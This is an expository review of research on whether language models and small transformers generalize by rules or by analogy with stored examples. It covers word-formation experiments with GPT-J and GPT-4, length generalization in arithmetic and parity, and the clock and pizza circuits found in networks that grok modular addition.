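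GPT-J dates from 2021 and is small by current standards, so Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) also tested the later GPT-4 on its choice of nouns, in a preprint under the same title. With frequency weighting, the exemplar model matched 80 per cent of GPT-4's answers for -ous and the rule learner matched 76 per cent. For -ive the figures were 50 and 48 per cent, no better than chance. GPT-4's training text is not public, so both models had to rely on the Pile, which may explain part of the poor fit. Even so, the evidence for analogy is weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-J.

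Twenty-two English speakers judged the same adjectives. For -ive, the exemplar model that counts each word once agreed with their majority choice 76 per cent of the time, GPT-J 63 per cent and GPT-4 44 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalize from how many different words follow a pattern, whereas these language models depend on how often each word occurs. But the majority choice is a weak standard here, because the speakers agreed with one another little more than they would by chance. Their agreement was 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

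### Words that GPT-J had already seen

GPT-J could still be using a rule for regular endings and analogy for variable ones, as the two-mechanism theory proposes for people. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on 48,995 real adjectives from the Pile with ten different endings. For 89.5 per cent of the adjectives, GPT-J gave the higher probability to whichever of the two nouns was more frequent in the Pile. It did so for 84 per cent of the adjectives in -ive, even though that ending is a poor guide to the noun, with only about 65 per cent taking -ity. GPT-J had evidently stored information about many individual words.

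They then selected adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured

confidence = log P(noun in the Pile) − log P(noun not in the Pile)

They argued that if a rule produces the noun, the noun's frequency should not affect GPT-J's confidence in it. They compared nouns that occur at most ten times with nouns that occur more than a hundred times. GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns for every adjective ending and with every prompt, even for -less and -ish, which almost always take -ness. The gain was larger for endings with more competition between -ity and -ness, and the degree of competition accounted for about 75 per cent of its variation. An exemplar model predicts this, because a well-remembered word has more influence when similar words are split between -ity and -ness. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of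 the ten endings.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The prediction about frequency comes from theories of the human mind in which speakers build regular forms by rule instead of storing them. But training a language model to predict text strengthens frequent words whether or not the model also has a rule. Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model could memorize examples but generalize only by rules, and frequency effects on familiar words cannot exclude this. For unfamiliar adjectives with regular endings, the only evidence is the identical scores in the table. The study did not examine GPT-J's internal activity, which might have shown whether the same components handle seen and unseen words.

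A comparison with human judgments suggests that GPT-J benefits less than people do from recognizing the parts of a word. Among 2,835 rare English words, people rated those that can be split into known parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than the others. GPT-J gave these words lower probabilities than the others, and its probabilities followed word frequency much more closely than the human ratings did.

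### Whether classes or individual words come first

Another way to look for abstraction is to follow a model through training. If it generalizes from stored cases, it should learn individual words first and classes of words later. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for this order in 450 versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, saved during training.

They compared 35 verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with 36 verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". After "gave it to the" one expects a recipient, perhaps "public", and after "walked to the" a place, perhaps "airport". For each verb they averaged GPT-2's next-word probabilities over many sentences. They measured how far apart two verbs were by the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their probability distributions P and Q:

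D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

Here H is entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. D is zero if the model predicts exactly the same words after both verbs.

Jian and Manning counted a class as learned once its verbs were reliably closer to one another than to verbs of the other class. They counted individual verbs as learned from when verbs within a class began to move apart. The giving and motion classes were learned about 50 training steps before their individual verbs. For another pair of classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray", the classes and the individual verbs were learned at the same time. In a comparison program that only counts the words near each verb, individual differences appeared before the classes. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 is biased towards learning abstractions first.

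Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, challenged this inference with simulated learners that cannot form abstractions at all. Each learner keeps separate counts for each verb and shares nothing between verbs. It estimates the probability of a word after a verb as

(times the word followed the verb + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words observed after that verb and V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words. The constant k makes the learner more cautious by adding k imaginary occurrences of every word. All words start with a probability of 0.1 per cent. With k = 0.01, a single observation raises the probability of the observed word to about 9 per cent. With k = 1, it rises only to 0.2 per cent.

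Changing k is enough to reverse the order in which class patterns and individual differences appear. With a small k, verbs of the same class quickly come to differ because different words happened to follow them first. With a large k, those early differences matter less and the shared pattern of the class appears sooner. Individual differences came first in 98 to 99 per cent of runs when k was 0.1 or less. When k was 1, the classes came first in 70 per cent of runs and individual differences in 17 per cent. Jian and Manning ran their counting program only with k = 0.5, so its result does not represent memorizers in general.

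The class milestone is also easier to reach than the individual one. A class counts as learned as soon as distances between classes reliably exceed distances within them, however small both are. In the simulations, individuals count as learned only once the average distance within a class passes 0.01. A memorizer whose estimates change slowly can therefore easily reach the class milestone first.

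The simulations use artificial word distributions and do not show that GPT-2 is a memorizer. But they do mean that the learning order is no longer evidence of abstraction, much as Pinker and Prince's rule learner undercut the evidence from the U-shaped curve. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that a network learns word-specific patterns and abstractions separately. Learning which words follow "give" includes learning what "give" has in common with "sell", and the same weights can hold both, as they did in Rumelhart and McClelland's network.

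### A Spanish pattern that models and people extend differently

*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) tests transformers on a Spanish verb pattern that has no obvious basis in sound or meaning. The verb "poner" (to put) has the stem pong- in "pongo" (I put) and in all six forms of the present subjunctive, such as "ponga". The other five present indicative forms, such as "pones" (you put), have the stem pon-.

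They trained five small transformer designs from scratch on Spanish verb forms, so their results may not carry over to large language models. Even when only a tenth of the training verbs followed the pattern, four of the five designs correctly grouped "I" forms with the subjunctive on real verbs they had not seen. The researchers then gave the models 15 invented verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. The task was to produce a third form of each verb from two given forms.

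Three of the designs ignored the order of the grammatical labels in their input. When the pattern was rare in training, they produced the expected stem in 79 to 88 per cent of subjunctive forms but in at most 4 per cent of "I" forms. The other designs got about half of each form right. People did better on the "I" form (37 per cent) than on the subjunctive (27 to 29 per cent). All the models had a higher average score than the people, so average scores alone would have hidden this difference.

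The three designs behaved as if they had learned a heuristic, "use the special stem in the subjunctive", which covers six of the seven forms. An algorithm for the whole pattern would also have covered the "I" forms, though people did not apply the pattern reliably either. The invented verbs also had stems that alternated between pairs such as bus- and but-, a consonant change that no Spanish verb has. The models may therefore have failed because this change was unfamiliar, not because they had failed to learn the pattern. Testing invented verbs with a familiar alternation, such as the one between pon- and pong-, would help separate these explanations.

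## Training on short problems and testing on long ones

Invented words rarely show cleanly whether a model is using a rule or an analogy, because almost any new word resembles known ones. Longer problems are a sharper test, because a procedure for adding numbers or copying a list works at any length, while lookup and exemplar retrieval can use only the shorter problems from training. Success on problems longer than any in training is called length generalization.

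Length also matters in practice because long examples are scarce, so a model has to learn to write long proofs mostly from short ones. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) plotted the lengths of proofs in a public archive and of solutions in a collection of mathematics problems, and found that long ones were rare in both.

### Commands for jumping and turning

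Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands. The commands use 13 words, and each translates into a single sequence drawn from six possible actions. "Jump left" becomes turn left, jump. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. "Around" repeats an action after each of four turns, so the short command "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions.

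Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks with an encoder and a decoder, as Kirov and Cotterell did for past tenses. When they held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8 per cent of those right. For the length test, they trained on all 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on the other 3,920, which take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 per cent right, although the training commands included every word and every way of modifying or joining commands.

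One network scored 13.8 per cent. Almost all its successes were on the shortest test sequences, with a steep drop between 25 and 26 actions, and all were on commands of eight or nine words. In training, every sequence of 20 or more actions had also come from a command of eight or nine words. The network therefore succeeded only on test commands that closely resembled its longest training commands, which suggests exemplar retrieval.

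A more mundane explanation is that the networks stopped too early, since they had never produced more than 22 actions. Lake and Baroni tested this by forcing them to continue until each sequence had the correct length. The best score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, so stopping early accounted for much of the failure. But accuracy still fell from 96 per cent at 24 actions to 23 per cent at 48.

Another SCAN test measured whether networks could use a familiar word in new combinations. In training, the networks saw "jump" only on its own, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. On new combinations such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2 per cent right. *Compositionality decomposed* reports that convolutional networks, a different design, later did better on SCAN but made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better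 conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

Lake and Baroni had suggested that networks might learn general rules if they practised on many tasks with similar rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they then trained networks on a changing stream of tasks that require combining known parts, and reported that networks can become as systematic as people. This addresses the objection about "jump twice" more directly than the one about length, because a network may combine familiar parts correctly and still fail when the output has to be longer than any it has produced.

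### Larger language models and the parity of a string

Anil and colleagues tested whether making models larger would solve the problem. They took versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with 244 million to 64 billion weights and trained them further on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Starting with "even" and switching at every 1 gives the right answer for a string of any length. The training strings had 10 to 21 digits, and the test strings had up to 40. Models of every size did well on lengths within the training range and failed on longer strings.

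To find out what the models had learned instead, Anil and colleagues fixed the length at 30 digits and varied only the number of 1s. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was always right within that range and no better than chance outside it. The training and test strings were the same length, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain this failure. Anil and colleagues infer that the models counted all the 1s at once and converted the count into an answer. This is like using a small lookup table keyed by the count, where the entry for 14 doesn't help the model find the answer for 24.

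They then trained models to write out the running parity after each digit. These models also failed on long strings. The errors began in the early steps, which the same models got right in short strings, so the models were probably reading the wrong digit. Padding the strings so that the relevant digit was always the same distance away helped, but substantial failures remained.

A few short worked examples in the prompt had more effect. When parity was restated as a series of coin flips, a LaMDA model with 128 billion weights could often write out correct solutions for up to 20 flips. After further training on prompts of this kind, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant, whereas the rate for models trained to write out steps without examples in the prompt jumped as soon as the string exceeded the training lengths. A procedure with occasional slips would be expected to produce a constant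 rate, while the jump suggests a method that works only within the trained range.

### Which tasks have a short transformer program

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve on longer ones. Many familiar procedures repeat a step once for every item in the input. A transformer cannot do this for arbitrarily long inputs while computing one token, because it has a fixed number of layers.

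They therefore defined RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer layer can easily carry out. A program can change each token separately, or search the earlier tokens for those that meet a condition and collect information from them. It cannot use loops. It can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

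Their conjecture is that a transformer that has fully learned its training range will probably extend to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The third condition addresses Kripke's problem that a finite set of answers can fit both addition and quus. If all the training examples have the same length, the simplest program that fits them may be one that works only at that length. Networks trained to count from one number to another did not generalize to longer sequences at all when every training sequence had the same length. When the training lengths varied, the networks counted almost perfectly on sequences up to twice as long as the longest training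 sequence.

A short program can copy any list in which no token occurs twice. Suppose the list is a, c, d, b and the network has already written a, c. It finds c in the original list and writes the token that follows it, d. The same step works anywhere in a list of any length. Networks trained on lists of up to 40 tokens copied lists of 50 perfectly.

This step fails if tokens can repeat. Suppose the list is a b a a b and the network has written the first a. The list contains three a's, followed by b, a and b, so searching for a does not determine the next token. The network has written one token and needs the second, and finding it requires matching positions in the copy to positions in the original. RASP-L does not allow that arithmetic on positions, and networks trained on lists with only two different tokens failed on longer ones, even though copying with and without repeats is practically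 the same task for a person.

### Reversed digits and index hints

Ordinary addition is hard for two reasons. The network writes the leftmost digit first, but that digit can depend on a carry from the far right. It also has to match the digits in each column, which again takes arithmetic on positions. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that accuracy was no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training.

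They then wrote each answer in reverse, with the last digit first, and put a letter, called an index hint, before every digit in the sum to mark its column. The sum 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9. To fill in column a, the network searches for the other two a's and finds 5 and 3.

The network can work out the carry from what it has already written. The digits in column b, 4 and 7, add up to 11, so they produce a carry. If they had added up to 9, they would produce a carry only if the column had received one, and the network would then have written 0 there instead of 9. The text therefore already contains the running state that a loop would have to keep track of.

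With index hints, networks extended to 50-digit sums of random numbers in both the ordinary and reversed formats. However, random numbers rarely produce long chains of carries. On sums like 381 + 619, in which a carry runs through every column, only networks using the reversed format extended to 50 digits. Once the training sums exceeded 40 digits, most of the 20 reversed-format networks trained at each length were perfect on these 50-digit sums. The ordinary format also has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one, and networks using that format extended to these sums only after the researchers added many long carries to the training data.

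The same idea let networks solve longer parity problems. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues put a hint before each digit and had the network write the hint for each 1, followed by the running parity. All the networks trained on strings of up to 40 digits then solved strings of 50. Anil and colleagues had also trained models to write out the running parity, but without hints to show which digit came next. However, writing out steps made the results worse for finding the most frequent token in a list, a task that already has a short program.

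Zhou, Bradley and colleagues claim only that RASP-L predicts success, and leave open whether trained networks contain anything like its programs. They classed tasks as hard when they could not write a short program for them, but such programs may still exist. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions the link between short programs and ease of learning. It suggests that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically at first, so a short program may not be easy to find. The conjecture also cannot predict how far beyond its training lengths a network will succeed, and an increase from 40 digits to 50 is small.

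### Position encodings

Transformers usually receive token order through a position encoding, a set of numbers that represents each token's position or the distance between two tokens. If the encoding has a separate entry for each position and no training input is longer than 60 tokens, the network has never used the entry for position 61. It may then fail on a longer sum even if it has learned how to add.

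In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of representing token position on sums with reversed digits and index hints. They trained networks on numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on up to 100. With an encoding called FIRE, which learns how to weight the distance between tokens relative to the length of the text, the best of ten networks scored more than 98 per cent at 100 digits. Accuracy with the other three, one of which had no explicit position encoding, fell visibly beyond 60 digits.

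The errors suggest that alignment matters so much because finding the right digits is harder for the networks than adding them. Without index hints, networks trained on 10-digit sums often used digits next to the correct ones on 11-digit sums. In a separate analysis, errors were about as common with a carry as without one.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, built the alignment into the encoding, so the text needed no index hints. Their Abacus Embeddings number the digits within each number, starting from the last digit, so all the digits in a column share a label. During training the numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so even short sums train the network on high labels. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, their networks reached up to 99 per cent accuracy at 100 digits and could still solve sums of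 120 digits.

The remaining limit also depends on the labels because, as McLeish and colleagues acknowledge, the encoding cannot extend beyond labels seen in training. With a starting value of at most 100 and numbers of about 20 digits, training covers labels up to roughly 120. A wider range of starting values would raise the limit.

The new labels contain no information about sums or carries, so the networks must have been able to learn those parts of addition all along, even though they failed with standard encodings. But the labels do line up the columns, which is itself a step of the addition procedure. The result shows that a transformer can learn the rest of the procedure well enough to add numbers several times longer than those in training, but not that it would discover the whole procedure from ordinary text.

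### The same training data with different outcomes

Zhou, Alon and colleagues also found that success on longer sums depends on chance. They trained ten networks on the same sums in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect within the training range, but on longer sums, as McLeish and colleagues summarize it, some were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others scored zero at 90. Changing the order of the training examples could have a similar effect, and a model with ten times as many weights was no more consistent.

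One failed network is therefore weak evidence about what a design can learn, and the best result of ten is a poor guide to what it usually learns. Networks with equal accuracy on short problems can also have learned different functions. These ten agreed on problems of up to 40 digits but diverged on longer ones.

Looped transformers are meant to provide the missing loop by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions can grow with the length of the problem. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extended the RASP-L idea to tasks that can be solved by repeating a short program, including addition and parity, and found that looped transformers generalized to longer problems than its baselines did.

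In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on sums of up to 60. Ordinary transformers with three or 60 layers failed soon after 20 digits. The best looped transformers remained accurate on much longer sums, but others with the same design failed almost as early as the ordinary ones. When the number of repetitions matched the number of digits, the standard deviation between runs in average accuracy on the longer sums was about 12 percentage points. For the ordinary transformers, the standard deviation was below one point because they all failed in much the same way.

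Kuo and colleagues suspected that the networks' method relied too heavily on an exact number of repetitions. Varying that number at random by up to five during training made the results more consistent and more accurate. Varying it by up to ten kept them consistent but lowered accuracy again. Networks that learned their own schedule often did better, but they sometimes settled reliably on a poor method. These accuracies are also somewhat overstated, because the researchers counted the best answer over all numbers of repetitions, and a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell which one was best.

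### From two digits to three

A single accuracy figure can also combine several failures. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separated them in transformers of one or two layers. The training set contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, including all 200 combinations of two digits with or without an incoming carry, so it covered every step that a three-digit sum requires. The networks still failed on three-digit sums, and Shintani then added training examples aimed at one obstacle at a time.

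| Obstacle | Test | Before, per cent | After targeted training, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Old sums with extra zeros, such as 049+007=0056 | 0.08 | 44.3 |
| Hundreds digit treated as a carry signal | Three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds | 0 | 4.5 |
| Upper digits right, lower digits wrong | The same kind of sum | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| Wrong tens digit | Sums that reach 1,000 or more | 66.4 | 82.2 |

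Each row comes from a separate experiment that started with a network whose training had already reduced the earlier obstacles, so the scores do not form a continuous series from row to row.

The first row shows a clear failure on problems that required no new arithmetic. The network got 92 per cent of sums such as 49+07=056 right, but almost none when the same sums were written with extra zeros. Encodings designed to mark place value did not solve this problem, and only training on the new layout did.

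The second obstacle is a missing rule. In a sum of two two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. A heuristic that uses only the carry therefore fits all 10,000 training sums, but it cannot produce the 5 in 241 + 320 = 561. Shintani found that the networks initially favored the carry signal over the correct digit by a wide margin. Training on targeted examples reversed this, while the same amount of extra training on old sums did not, but few complete answers were right at that stage. The networks are tiny, so the order of the obstacles may differ in larger ones.

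Longer inputs usually contain new positions and also place related tokens further apart. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept the input at 256 tokens and changed only the distance. They trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them with shorter and longer delays. Accuracy fell at delays outside the trained range.

Networks without an explicit position encoding generalized best to new delays, and RoPE, the standard encoding in large language models, did worst. But in the addition experiments of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, the FIRE encoding worked better than no explicit encoding, so the best choice seems to depend on the task. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the range of new delays the networks could handle grew more slowly than the training range.

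### How far a success extends

A network that solves longer problems than it trained on may still fail on even longer ones. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained on reversed sums of up to 16 digits and on related tasks, such as adding without carries, of up to 32 digits. Some could then add numbers of up to 32 digits, but their accuracy was low beyond that. A test that stopped at 30 digits could have wrongly suggested that these networks could add numbers of any length.

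A model can pass tests on very long problems and still fail on short ones. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) discusses the Neural GPU, an earlier network that learned binary addition from numbers of up to 20 digits. Its best versions correctly added random 2,000-digit numbers, yet every trained version failed on some highly regular numbers with only a few digits. Long random sums contain mostly short runs of consecutive carries, so adding more digits does not necessarily test the difficult cases.

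Papazov and colleagues trained a different kind of network on the individual steps of a program that reads and writes symbols on a grid. The network learned decimal addition from 225 examples with at most three digits. It made no errors in their tests up to 2,450 digits, where the computer ran out of memory. At each length they tested some random pairs of numbers and all 100 pairs in which each number repeats a single digit, which they had found to be the hardest cases. They point out that no general method can decide whether two such programs agree on every input, so their tests can only increase confidence that the network adds correctly, not prove it.

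Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, reports perfect addition of numbers with a million digits after training on 16 digits. Wei argues that any accuracy below 100 per cent proves that a network has not learned the rule. That standard is too strict, because people who know column addition also make mistakes. In the networks of Zhou, Alon and colleagues that generalized to 100 digits, more than 90 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and with FIRE the errors followed no systematic pattern. These networks seem more likely to have applied the procedure unreliably than to have lacked it.

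Unlike a transformer, Wei's network is designed to apply one local rule at every position and repeat it until the result stops changing, so it cannot learn one rule for the tenth column and another for the thousandth. That constraint is a better reason to expect correct sums at two million digits than the successful test at one million.

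## Modular addition: a small network that moves from memorizing to computing

Tests on longer sums can suggest that a network has learned a general procedure, but they don't show what the procedure is. Researchers have worked out the procedure in detail for one small task, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

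### A long delay before generalization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete the tables of mathematical operations. The table for division modulo 97, for example, has one cell for each pair of inputs. The networks trained on a random selection of cells and were tested on the rest. Every number was a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes before 6. The networks could therefore learn which symbols behave alike only from the training cells, whereas an invented verb such as "plip" sounds like verbs in a network's training data.

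A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all the training cells right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other cells barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to approach 100 per cent. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking. Someone testing the network after 10,000 steps would have concluded that it had only memorized its training data.

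The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. In a task on rearrangements of five objects, when the networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, cutting the data by 1 per cent lengthened the median training time by 40 to 50 per cent. On some tables, the networks did not generalize within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training cells, even when these made up 95 per cent of the table.

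### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reconstructed the procedure that such a network learns for addition modulo 113. The table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells, and they used 30 per cent of them for training. Their one-layer transformer read two numbers and an equals sign, then scored each of the 113 possible answers. It had roughly 226,000 weights, about 18 per cell, which was too many for the counting argument to rule out a lookup table. The network fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000.

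The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a gets the angle 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle once, and with k = 2 they go around twice. Adding p to a number adds k full turns, returning it to the same point. A sum of p or more therefore lands on the point for its remainder, without a separate step to subtract p.

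The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle. Writing w for 2πk/p, the procedure has four steps:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the coordinates of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Compare the sum with each possible answer c: cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
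4. Add up the results for the different frequencies.

The score of an answer is therefore

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at any whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every term equals 1. In an example with p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, a + b is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

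| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

All the wrong answers get the same score. If k runs from 0 to 6, the seven angles for a wrong answer are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The term for k = 0 is 1, and the terms for k = 4, 5 and 6 equal those for k = 3, 2 and 1. So 1 + 2 × score = 0, and the score is −0.5.

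For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network relied on only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would have left very little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. Because 14 × 8 = 112, an answer that is off by eight is almost one full turn away at frequency 14 and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the right one.

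The second step requires multiplying a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention layer can do this because it multiplies the information it takes from each token by a weight, and in this network the weights rose and fell as waves in a and b. The multilayer perceptron completed the step.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Fourier analysis breaks a series of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the network's embedding, a table that lists 128 numbers for each symbol. Only six of the 56 frequencies were more than negligible, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. A weighted sum of the formula's five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores across all pairs and answers.

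To check that the network depends on these waves, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the scores and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, and removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of the activity had been slightly harmful. They then trained four more networks from different random starting weights. Each used its own set of three or four frequencies, and removing those made it perform worse than chance.

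This evidence is stronger than any available for past tenses or invented words because it specifies the whole calculation and includes interventions that could have shown the account was wrong.

### The procedure grows before accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could go back through the training run and measure the procedure and the memorized answers separately. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the scores, which shows how well the procedure would do alone. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs to see how well it would do with only the memorized answers.

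Up to pass 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was only memorizing. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose, so the network relied less and less on memorization to answer its training pairs. The restricted loss began to fall, but the loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. That loss fell between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights shrank sharply and most of the memorized answers disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes these answers as noise that had been hampering the procedure.

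The sudden jump in accuracy thus came at the end of a gradual change. For some 8,000 passes, the network contained a partly built procedure that a test of its answers alone would have missed. But these measures require the frequencies of the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would occur. A network also does not have to memorize first. Their networks generalized without a delay when trained on at least 60 per cent of the table, and did not generalize within 40,000 passes when trained on 10 or 20 per cent.

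Some of the "unseen" pairs in such experiments are reversals of training pairs. Since a + b = b + a, a network that has stored the answer to 5 + 4 can get 4 + 5 right by ignoring the order. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that their network could already do this while it was still memorizing, although it failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order. When 30 per cent of the table is used for training, this shortcut covers only about 30 per cent of the unseen pairs, so it cannot explain near-perfect accuracy. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, ruled out the shortcut by withholding both orders of each test pair. Their network, which generates images and used pictures of letters as its numbers, still grokked the task and combined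 the numbers by the same trigonometric identities.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that represent numbers as points on circles can add them in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. One had standard attention and used the procedure above, which they call the clock. The other had constant attention, so it could not use attention weights to multiply, and it learned a procedure they call the pizza.

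The pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 2 and 6 add up to 8, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 4. The same is true of 3 and 5. The pair 10 and 10 also gives 8 modulo 12, but its midpoint is at 10, opposite 4. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it. This requires absolute values instead of products, and a multilayer perceptron computes absolute values easily.

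The weak spot is a pair of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The score for a single frequency includes this weakness as an extra factor:

pizza score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. It also helps distinguish the two algorithms, because the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between a and b in the pizza but not in the clock. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in the representation of each number. The pizza uses only the average of the two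 representations, so changing either one should have the same effect. The similarity of the two effects was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the one with standard attention.

The pizza network was 33 per cent accurate with one circle and 91 per cent accurate with three. Numbers that are opposite at one frequency can be close together at another, so the circles make up for one another's weak spots. A single pizza circle resembles a heuristic because it works only for some differences between a and b. Several circles together come close to an algorithm for the whole table.

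He and colleagues explain mathematically how many such imperfect parts can produce an exact answer. In their two-layer networks, each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which grow at different rates until one dominates. The dominant frequency tends to be one that started out strong, with its waves in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights nearly aligned. Each neuron's contribution to the answer is biased, but most of the biases cancel out across the layer. In an idealized network with every frequency equally represented, the right answer always scores highest, although two wrong answers, 2a and 2b modulo p, still get a boost half as large as the right one's. In the example with 5 and 4, these wrong answers would be 3 and 1.

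Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one procedure to the other, and some networks used neither. Circles in the embedding are therefore weak evidence of how the network does the rest of the calculation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm that would cover these different circuits. Whether two networks share an algorithm then depends on how detailed the description is.

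### Why training replaces the memorized answers

A network that already gets every training pair right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights. With it, training minimizes

total loss = loss on the training pairs + (α/2) × sum of the squared weights

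where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even after every answer is right, higher scores for the right answers reduce the first term, but they usually require larger weights, which increase the second. If two circuits both give the right answers, training will favour the more efficient one, which produces the same scores with smaller weights.

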